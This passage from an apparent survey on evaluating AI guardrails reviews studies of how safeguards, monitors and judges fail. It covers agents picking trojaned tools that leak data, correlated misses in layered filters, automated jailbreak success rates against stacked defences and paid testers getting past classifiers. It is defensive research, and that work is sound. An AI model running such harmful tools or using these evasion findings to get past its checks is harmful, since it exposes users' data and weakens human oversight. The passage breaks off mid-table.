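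Every task contained a planted hazard, so the share of unsafe runs does not estimate how often agents cause damage in normal use. But the comparison shows that a score for single actions can poorly predict safety over a whole task. If the shop tests its guardrail on a list of proposed refunds, it also needs to run complete conversations and then check what changed in the order database and the payment system.

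### Correct results from harmful runs

Checking the final result may not be enough either. Suppose the shop's assistant uses another company's program to make receipts. The program produces a correct receipt but also sends the customer's address to a stranger. An output filter that examines the receipt would not detect this.

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) built tests of this kind after a real incident. OpenAI had released a tool that finds and removes personal data in documents. Someone published a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The copy had the same description and function, but it also loaded software that steals information.

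In the tests, an agent had to complete an ordinary task, such as removing personal data from a document or transcribing speech. It could choose from three programs with similar names and read their code before running one. All three gave the same correct result, but one also did something forbidden, such as sending data out, reading an unrelated file or writing outside its folder. The researchers ran everything in an isolated environment and recorded what each program did.

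In the first study, four models completed 180 trials and every output was correct, but the agent had run the harmful program in 27 trials. All 27 were among the 60 trials in which that program came first in the list. In a larger study of 20 models, agents ran the harmful program in 167 of 1,500 trials. The rate ranged from zero for seven models to 33% for North Mini Code.

The seven models that scored zero never ran the harmful program when a safe alternative was available. When Xu and colleagues offered only the harmful program, the same models ran it in 55 of 175 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol ran it in three of 25 trials and Kimi K3 in 14 of 25. The zeros had depended on the safe alternative as well as on the models, so they did not mean that a model would recognise the harmful program and refuse to use it.

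Xu and colleagues also prove that no judge can always tell harmful runs from harmless ones using only the request, input and output. Suppose all three are the same in a harmful run and a harmless one. A judge that sees nothing else is just as likely to call the harmless run harmful as the harmful one. If the two runs are equally likely, the judge is right at most half the time. To do better, it needs a record of the run, such as which program ran, which files it opened and where it sent data.

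Instructing the agent to compare all three programs helped. When the harmful program came first and its harmful code was easy to find, the agent ran that code in 27 of 60 trials without the instruction and in none with it. In another test, Xu and colleagues sometimes placed the harmful code deeper, in files that the main file loads. There, the instruction reduced the number of trials in which the agent ran the code from 34 of 216 to 9. The instruction made almost no difference on two new kinds of task, where 26 of 60 trials went wrong without it and 25 of 60 with it.

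One of the three programs was always harmful in these trials, so the rates do not indicate how often a shop would pick a harmful program in practice. The proof applies whenever a harmful run can produce the same output as a harmless one, regardless of those rates.

### Moving a guardrail to another interface

A shop might reuse its chat filter to check the record of each run, but a record of tool calls looks very different from a customer's message, even if both concern the same fraudulent refund. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guardrails work on kinds of input they were not trained on.

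They used three collections: ATBench, which contains records of long agent runs, and PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, in which the guardrail has to judge behaviour against a written policy supplied with each case. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe cases a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Guardrail | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
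|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Records of agent runs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Written policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several interfaces | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard-4B scored highest of all the guardrails on PolicyGuardBench and lowest on ATBench. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B scored between 66 and 86 on eight standard tests with prompts and replies but 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench, so no one could have predicted the low score from those eight tests.

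The guardrails' confidence scores were also unreliable. Pham and colleagues found that every openly available guardrail they compared had at least one collection on which its confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points on average. If the shop had chosen a blocking threshold using chat messages, it could be far too strict or too lenient for tool records.

The researchers made their own guardrail, UniGuard-0.6B, by retraining Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. They had a model rewrite 1,000 cases from public collections into other forms, such as a long conversation, a record of one agent's actions or a record of several agents working together. They then trained the guardrail to treat different forms of the same case alike. Its average F1 score on the three collections rose by 45 points, and its scores on the eight standard tests barely changed.

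The three collections differ in their cases as well as their formats, so the drops in the table are not due to format alone. The large improvement after retraining suggests that format matters a great deal, though. Pham and colleagues do not claim that their guardrail would work with new tools, policies or subject areas, and they note that artificial records may be simpler than real ones.

### Joining two protocols

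Agents from different companies need shared rules, called protocols, for calling tools and passing tasks to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks. A company that uses both may connect them through a bridge, a program that passes messages between them.

Suppose the shop's tool protocol requires the customer's consent before the assistant cancels an order, but the protocol the assistant uses to delegate tasks does not. If the bridge passes the cancellation to another agent through the delegation protocol, that agent can cancel the order without asking anyone, and no step breaks either protocol's rules.

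In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) looked for such problems with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal model can reach. They modelled five ways of connecting protocols and checked 21 properties in total, such as whether a fault on one side can give agents on the other side extra powers. The checker found violations of 20, including all five properties checked for the arrangement in which one tool server passes requests on to another, which Zheng and Zhang describe as the most widely used.

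Zheng and Zhang report that no analysis of a single protocol could have detected any of the 20 violations. This is partly true by definition, because the properties concern what happens across a connection between protocols. The protocols were also unsafe separately. When Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against 11 security principles, they found 33 violations in the 55 protocol-principle pairs. Their results therefore differ from Spera's example, in which both parts are safe until someone combines them. In several of the joined models, an existing weakness in one protocol caused further damage in the other.

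The results are preliminary. The models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities. People had to interpret written specifications to build them, so some violations may come from the models rather than the protocols. Zheng and Zhang had not yet published tests of the joined protocols on real software. Still, a bridge is easy to leave out of a test plan because it belongs to neither protocol. In these models, its actions could also be missing from the logs on both sides.

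### What a tester has to list

To describe a case fully, a tester has to record every component that receives the output, what that component has permission to do, and its state at the time. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

| Receiver | Permissions | State that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser | Can it run programs that arrive in a reply? | Is the customer logged in? |
| Order database | Can the assistant only read, or also change and delete? | Which orders are open? |
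| Payment system | How much can it pay, and to which cards? | Which number settings does it use, and has the card just changed? |
| Receipt program | Which files and network addresses can it reach? | Which version is installed? |
| Refund agent | Can it act without the customer's consent? | What have other agents already changed? |
| Employee | Can this person approve any amount? | Which details does the screen show? |

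The tester also has to check the receivers together, since the account agent and the refund agent each look harmless alone. If each of the six receivers has two possible sets of permissions and four relevant states, there are 8^6 = 262,144 combinations, not counting different messages. Covering every combination for each pair of receivers takes at least 64 tests.

Covering arrays may work better here than for conversations, because payment systems and databases are mostly ordinary software, the kind the interaction rule fits. The rule is less reliable for the refund agent and the employee.

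Some of these combinations need no test if the payment system enforces a limit on every refund, whatever the assistant writes. For the rest, a test result applies only to the receivers, permissions and states that the tester recorded, and any of them can change after the test.

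## Do several guardrails cover each other's gaps?

Every guardrail has gaps, so companies usually combine several and hope that one will stop what another misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth. If the shop's input filter and output filter each miss 10% of harmful cases, and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful cases (10% of 10%) get past both.

How much extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, the system still fails 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The paper is about ways of training models, but the same arithmetic applies to guardrails.

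### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every guardrail in a stack misses. For two guardrails with the same miss rate m, it is

m² + φm(1 − m)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both guardrails miss exactly the same cases. If each misses 10%, the formula gives:

| φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
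| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With φ = 0.5, the second guardrail cuts the miss rate by 4.5 percentage points, half of the nine points that independence would give.

If two guardrails have different miss rates, p and q, the rate at which both miss is pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where φ is the correlation between their misses. This joint rate can never be higher than the smaller of p and q. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent but could be as high as 5%, so knowing each guardrail's accuracy still leaves a tenfold range.

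Guardrails' misses can be correlated even if the guardrails share no code, data or maker, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one in ten fraudulent refund requests is cleverly worded, and each of two filters misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of fraudulent requests get past both filters, a correlation of φ = 0.25.

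### Programs written independently

The doubt about independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

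The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared failures occurred at more than one university. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

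Critics blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with other programs. They also stressed that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for their own programs. Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and voting among three programs cut that nearly twentyfold, to 0.004%. The published failure rates imply that with independent programs, voting would have cut it several hundredfold, to about 0.0001%.

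Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and voting groups of three averaged 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

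Three programs that decide by majority vote fail as a group when two of them fail. If any one guardrail in a stack can block a case, a harmful case gets through only when all of them miss it. Both arrangements lose much of their benefit when the programs or guardrails fail on the same cases.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how often safeguards fail together around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They used seven safeguards:

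- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- a guard model that classifies prompts and replies
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations
- an added instruction that encourages refusals
- a component that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the replies

The study ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, three times, using 100 harmful requests. The attack adapted to the safeguard it faced. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation (φ) ranged from 0.488 to 0.646.

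These figures are not enough to show that the safeguards share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard, and φ between two of those runs averaged 0.620. The highest φ for any pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, while the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards fail together more than two runs of the same attack do.

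Much of the correlation arose because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, whichever safeguard is used. Adjusting for this lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the same adjustment lowered the average by only 34%.

These correlations compare results by request rather than by message, because the attack worded each request differently for each safeguard. In a working system, all the guardrails check the same message, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards had a φ of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. A high correlation can thus mean that two guardrails have thresholds too loose to stop anything.

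The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Its φ with the other six safeguards was between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are weak evidence that it fails independently of the others, because it had almost no misses to compare with theirs. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis is informative for weak safeguards but not for strong ones, and they leave the problem open.

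Suppose two guardrails each miss one harmful case in 1,000. The rate at which both miss the same case is one in a million if their misses are independent, and about one in 2,000 if their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.5. A test of 1,000 harmful cases would still have a 61% chance of showing no joint misses by the correlated pair. It would take about 6,000 harmful cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

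The guard model's strength also depended on the attack. A second automated attack succeeded against it 19% of the time, with only one thirtieth as many attempts as the first.

Finally, the researchers attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks got past the other six safeguards. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points. If the stack had failed only on requests where each of the six had failed separately, the rate would have been 47%. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

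The stack also produced many false blocks. Vicuna alone refused eight of 100 harmless prompts, and the full stack refused 83. Of those 83, 60 were also refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately, and the other 23 were refused only when the safeguards ran together. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so later ones check different text than they did in separate tests.

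### Rules and model judges

The safeguards in that study all surrounded the same model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five guardrails that are less alike. Each checks an agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One is a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for known patterns, and the other four are language models acting as judges.

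Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. The misses below are shares of those 560:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Replacing one judge with the rules cut the joint miss rate by three quarters, even though the rules were less accurate than that judge. The two judges' figures correspond to a correlation (φ) of about 0.43.

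Both judges in the table were Claude models from Anthropic, but judges from different companies also made similar mistakes. A DeepSeek model had a φ of 0.27 to 0.44 with the other four judges and 0.06 with the rules. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average φ of 0.39 between pairs when nine language models judged the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas the expected number was less than one item in total if their mistakes were independent. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

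A guardrail's own accuracy also did not predict how much it added to other guardrails. When Yang gave the rule set extra patterns for cloud services, its miss rate fell by a fifth. But the extra patterns added nothing to any group of three judges, because each group had already caught the actions they matched.

The good result for rules plus a judge has several limits. There were only seven joint misses, so their rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judge's, but formal tests could not show that they were independent. The rules also had an advantage on most of the 1,119 actions, because developers had tuned them on 300 and patched them after seeing failures on another 630.

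The remaining 189 actions concerned areas the rules did not target. Of the 87 that needed blocking, the rules missed 46, or 53%. A guardrail with that miss rate would let through about half of what another guardrail missed, even if their errors were independent. The study also did not test anyone trying to get past the guardrails. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to block it.

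The results also depend on whether a guardrail's request for a person to review an action counts as a catch, as it does in the table. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and compared adding the rules with adding the fourth judge. If review requests count as catches, the rules caught 31 actions the three judges had missed, totaled across the four groups, and the fourth judge caught 21. If they count as misses, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. The second count fits a shop with no employee available to review refunds.

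### A cause that disables every layer

Some failures affect all guardrails at once, such as a server fault that switches every filter off. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for AI systems, gives a bound for this situation. Let γ be the probability of an event that could disable every layer, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be upper limits on the layers' miss rates when it does not occur. If the layers are independent in its absence, the joint miss rate is at most

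γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

The first term covers the cases where the event occurs, in which we assume every layer misses. The second covers the remaining cases, where the miss rates multiply as usual.

Suppose 0.5% of the shop's harmful requests involve an order in a foreign currency, and all its guardrails compare amounts without checking currencies. Each guardrail independently misses 10% of the other harmful requests.

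| Guardrails | Limit with the shared flaw | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.45% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.50% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.60% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.50% | 0.0001% |

The third guardrail still helps, but adding more cannot bring the limit below 0.5%. If the shop wants to certify a joint miss rate of 0.1%, it has to fix the currency check first. Eslamimehr lists other things that layers may share, including training data, base models, definitions of harm and infrastructure, and argues for using different ones in each layer.

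The true joint miss rate may be lower than the formula lets the shop certify, because a server fault, for example, might disable only some of the filters. But the shop has to estimate γ, and the estimate will leave out any shared flaw that nobody has noticed. If the shop assumes nothing about how misses are related, it can claim only that the joint miss rate is no higher than its best guardrail's.

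### Guardrails that inspect different things

As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second guardrail still reduces harm whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, even if the two guardrails tend to miss the same things. It is most likely to do so if it uses information the first lacks. The payment system's check for earlier refunds, for example, uses records that are not in the customer's message.

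In tests of Anthropic's defences against requests for help with dangerous weapons, one guardrail that saw the whole exchange did at least as well as two that each saw a part. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads each reply together with the request. Paid testers found two serious ways past the single classifier in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two filters. The rate was about half as high, though with only two successes the difference could be due to chance.

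Cunningham and colleagues then combined a classifier of the text with a probe of the model's internal activations. On stored attacks, the two appeared to pick up different signals, and together they could offer stronger protection than either alone. The finished system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, partly because the first stage cannot refuse anything by itself and only passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage. This reduces false blocks, but a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, so the first stage has to be very sensitive.

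Gorbett and colleagues found less benefit from reading activations. They had pairs of open models judge whether factual claims were true and measured the share of false claims that both accepted. Using probes instead of the models' written answers cut this share from 13% to 9%. The whole improvement came from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose slightly. The study tested factual claims rather than harmful requests, but it shows why a lower φ alone is weak evidence that a stack is safer.

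To find out whether a second guardrail helps, the shop would have to run both on the same harmful cases and record both decisions, even when the first blocks the case. It could then count how many of the first guardrail's misses the second catches. The shop should leave out any cases used to write the rules or train the filters, and it should compare cases of similar difficulty before attributing shared misses to the guardrails. It also needs to run the model without guardrails, because blocking a prompt that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm.

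A fair comparison between one guardrail and two holds the rate of false blocks constant. Two guardrails that each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests together block 9.75% of them if they are independent. The shop might do better by making one guardrail stricter instead of using both, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari found with Jev's input filter.

The shop can find some shared errors even without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite claims, exactly one of which must be true. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The shop could ask two model judges whether a refund is within the limit and, separately, whether it exceeds the limit. This method misses cases where both judges confidently give the same wrong answers to both questions, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

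To test for deliberate misuse, the shop also needs people to attack the complete stack, because testing each guardrail separately made the six-guardrail stack look ten percentage points safer than it was.

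## How is the coverage of a safety test suite measured?

Anyone who tests a complete stack has to decide when to stop. A test-coverage figure can help, but only if the tester first defines what there is to cover. Covering arrays and tools such as ASTRAL use a grid of input features, but prompts in the same cell can have different results. Researchers have also tried measuring coverage against three other things: patterns of activity inside the model, safety rules drawn from an existing benchmark (a fixed collection of tests), and a developer's published safety claims.

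### Activity inside the model

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. If a line never runs, the tests can't reveal a mistake in it. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number for each input. Neuron coverage is

neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

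Suppose a network has six neurons, and in the tests four of them produce outputs above 0 and one produces an output above 0.75. Neuron coverage is then 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

Researchers hoped that tests that activate more neurons would find more errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked this with 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classify images or steer a car. They modified two standard methods for making misleading images so that the images also activated more neurons. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. The images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. They warn against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage,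 but they don't call the measure useless.

The results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on models ranging from BERT to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures were better at detecting variety. Coverage rose as expected with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the balance between categories in 30 of 33. New activity therefore mostly indicates that an input differs from earlier ones, whether or not it causes an error.

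Some newer measures use the variation in neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that one of these, called NLC, can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the +10 and −10 tests come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall as tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum.

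### Counting only activity related to safety

Most of a language model's activity has nothing to do with harm. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure only the part that varies between harmful prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested.
2. A program runs these prompts through the model and records the activations in its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. Each direction counts as one safety feature. On one model, the prompts that scored highest on one feature were about weapons, and those that scored highest on another were about self-harm.
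3. The program gives each test prompt a score on every feature, which is how far its activations lie from the calibration average in that direction.
4. Six criteria turn these scores into coverage figures.

Three of the criteria treat each feature separately. They measure the share of features that exceed a threshold in at least one test, the share that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and the share of intensity levels that the tests reach.

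The other three concern combinations of features. Two of them sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, then count how many clusters the tests reach and how many contain a test far from the centre. The last is pairwise concept coverage:

pairs of features that exceed the threshold together in at least one prompt / all pairs of features

With 64 features there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. In one test, the prompt that raised the score the most activated 24 features and so covered 276 pairs, or 14%, although it only asked how the model protects user data from hackers. A prompt can thus cover many pairs without asking for anything harmful. The measure is also less strict than a pairwise covering array, which would also need tests in which only one of the two features is active and tests in which neither is.

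All six criteria measure shares of a fixed total, so they meet the three conditions Kim and colleagues set. NLC does not meet these conditions, and its score for one suite fell by 3.88% when Wei and colleagues added paraphrased prompts.

To see whether RACC rewards useful tests, they extended a plain suite of harmful prompts in four ways. The prompts came from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench. The table shows the average change in coverage for three open models, using all six RACC criteria and five neuron measures:

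| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases of earlier prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful attack prompts | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron measures more than anything else did, but barely changed RACC. This difference matters when the measures are used to choose tests. Wei and colleagues built a pool of candidate tests, half of them paraphrases or harmless prompts, and used each measure to select half of the pool. On SORRY-Bench, 70% of the tests selected with RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures. Random selection would give about 50%.

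The evidence that RACC favours successful attacks over other harmful prompts is weaker. Wei and colleagues reran the default settings on one model, Vicuna, as part of a test of different settings. This time, on both collections, ordinary harmful prompts raised five of the six scores more than successful attacks did.

The scores also depend on choices that the tester makes. One suite's pairwise coverage on Vicuna was 77%, 32% or 15%, depending on the threshold, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing suites under the same settings. Suites about harms outside the calibration set also scored 25% lower on average than suites about harms inside it. Wei and colleagues consider this a strength of RACC, because it shows that the score reflects the chosen concepts. But if the shop leaves refund fraud out of its calibration set, tests for refund fraud will add little to its score, and the shop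 won't be able to tell from the score if those tests are missing.

Like other methods that read activations, RACC doesn't work on a rented closed model. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

### Rules drawn from a benchmark

An agent can pass every test in a benchmark and still cause harm in a situation the benchmark leaves out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited three benchmarks for tool-using agents to see how many such situations the benchmarks miss.

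The first step is to turn the benchmark into rules. For each test case, a language model writes a rule that starts with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is specific enough to prevent the unsafe action when added to the agent's instructions. A program selects the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the one that fixes the most remaining cases, and so on. People then remove duplicates. For the email tasks in the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, this left 12 rules.

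Next, a language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists 25 ways a chain of tool calls could go wrong. It writes 20 concrete cases for each, or 500 in all. The users in these cases don't have to be malicious. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly financial results to "the billing head". The contact search finds an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to the contractor.

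Finally, the program adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time while the agent attempts the new cases. A case drops out as soon as a judge model rates the agent's actions as safe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe after the last rule is added.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate for email was 56.4%, or 282 cases. Over all 12 settings in the main test, it ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% for that agent. Other agents had very different rates on the email tasks:

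| Agent | Uncovered email cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% |

The benchmark is the same in every row, so the rate also depends on the agent. A case counts as covered if the agent would have handled it safely without any rules, and an agent can also ignore a rule that applies. Chen and colleagues only added the rules to the instructions, but a guardrail that enforced them outside the model might stop more cases.

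The 56.4% is also not an estimate of how much real email risk the benchmark misses. The model writing new cases was instructed to discard failures that simple rules would easily block, which raises the rate. Chance lowers it, because each email case is run up to 12 times and a single safe run removes the case. If an agent acts unsafely in 90% of a case's runs regardless of the rules, and the runs are independent, the case has only a 28% chance of being unsafe in all 12.

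Chen and colleagues examined how the rate changes with the number of tests by taking the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 cases from a pool of 1,000, in two settings. The uncovered rate rose at first, then levelled off at a value that depended on the setting. They interpret the rise as progress towards broader coverage, but they don't claim that any number of tests would be complete, because there is no limit to the possible unsafe interactions.

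Uncovered cases can keep accumulating after their rate levels off. If it settles at 50%, half of all further cases are still uncovered. A better sign that uncovered cases are running out would be that new kinds of failure stop appearing. Chen and colleagues sorted the uncovered cases by how the error arises, at which step it occurs, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most settings, more than half were of kinds missing from the benchmark. In one such case, the agent replied to the right invoice but took the payment link from a different email. The remaining cases were of kinds that the benchmark did contain, so the rules had failed to carry over to new examples.

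### Claims that developers publish

Developers usually describe a new model's safety in a document called a system card. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a method for testing the safety claims in these documents. LEST extracts the claims, finds benchmark prompts relevant to each one, and looks for contradictions in the model's replies.

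They applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, looking at self-harm, violence and bias. The benchmark was 97 prompts selected from SORRY-Bench.

| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Safety claims found | 56 |
| Claims that prompts can test | 29 |
| Testable claims with at least one relevant benchmark prompt | 17 |
| Claims that compliance with a harmful request would contradict | 11 |
| Such claims with at least one relevant benchmark prompt | 9 |
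| Such claims that a reply contradicted | 6 |

Of the 27 claims that prompts can't test, 18 describe internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. Another six are about a single component, such as a guardrail, and a customer who can only send prompts to the whole system can't check them.

A prompt on the same topic as a claim doesn't necessarily test it. If a system card states that a model responds supportively to people in distress, a request for dangerous instructions gives no evidence either way. Compliance can even confirm a claim, such as the statement in the documents that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts.

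Deciding which prompts test which claims takes judgement, and some of the six contradictions depend on a broad reading. In the paper's main example, the claim that the model did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs appears in a discussion of results on a benchmark of questions about social bias. Moshood and colleagues treat this as a general statement about the model and count a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample.

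### What the judge's errors do to the figures

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the original 97 prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93, so both models looked very safe. Moshood and colleagues then used a program to alter the wording while trying to preserve the intent, and gave both models 1,836 altered prompts. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. In 312 cases, a model had refused the original prompt but appeared to comply with an altered version.

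Three researchers checked all 312 by hand:

| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The alteration had changed the harmful intent | 159 |
| The researchers could not agree about the intent | 18 |
| The reply did not really comply | 94 |
| Compliance was unclear, or the researchers could not agree | 22 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

Only 6.1% of the apparent failures were confirmed. Anyone who relied on the judge models alone would have reported 16 times as many.

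In the 94 cases, the judge models had misread the reply. The 159 cases came from faulty tests, in which the altered request was no longer harmful. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% had kept the harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 apparent failures had. Faulty tests are more common among apparent failures because a model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 altered prompts are still harmful and 100 are not, and the model answers 1% of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. That gives nine real failures and 50 false ones.

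Running the tests again doesn't remove these errors, because they can recur as consistently as real failures. Moshood and colleagues sent each of the 312 prompts to the same model four more times, and the judge models classified about 80% of the new replies as compliance.

Judge models can also miss failures. In 3,417 of the altered tests, the models had refused the original prompt. The judge models found no failure in 3,105 of these, and nobody checked those replies by hand. If one in 100 of them was a real failure, the total would be about 50 failures, not 19.

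Human judges are more reliable but not perfect. Moshood and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the judges agreed. Kappa is 0 if judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.557 for the check of the 312 cases, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

A short formula shows how both kinds of error affect a coverage figure. Let f be the true share of tests that end in harm, u the share of harmful outcomes that the judge misses, and v the share of harmless outcomes that it labels harmful. The judge then reports a share of

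f × (1 − u) + (1 − f) × v

The best judge that Ugarte and colleagues found for ASTRAL missed 9% of unsafe replies and mislabelled about 2.5% of safe ones. With those error rates, the formula gives:

| True share of harmful outcomes | Share the judge reports |
|---|---|
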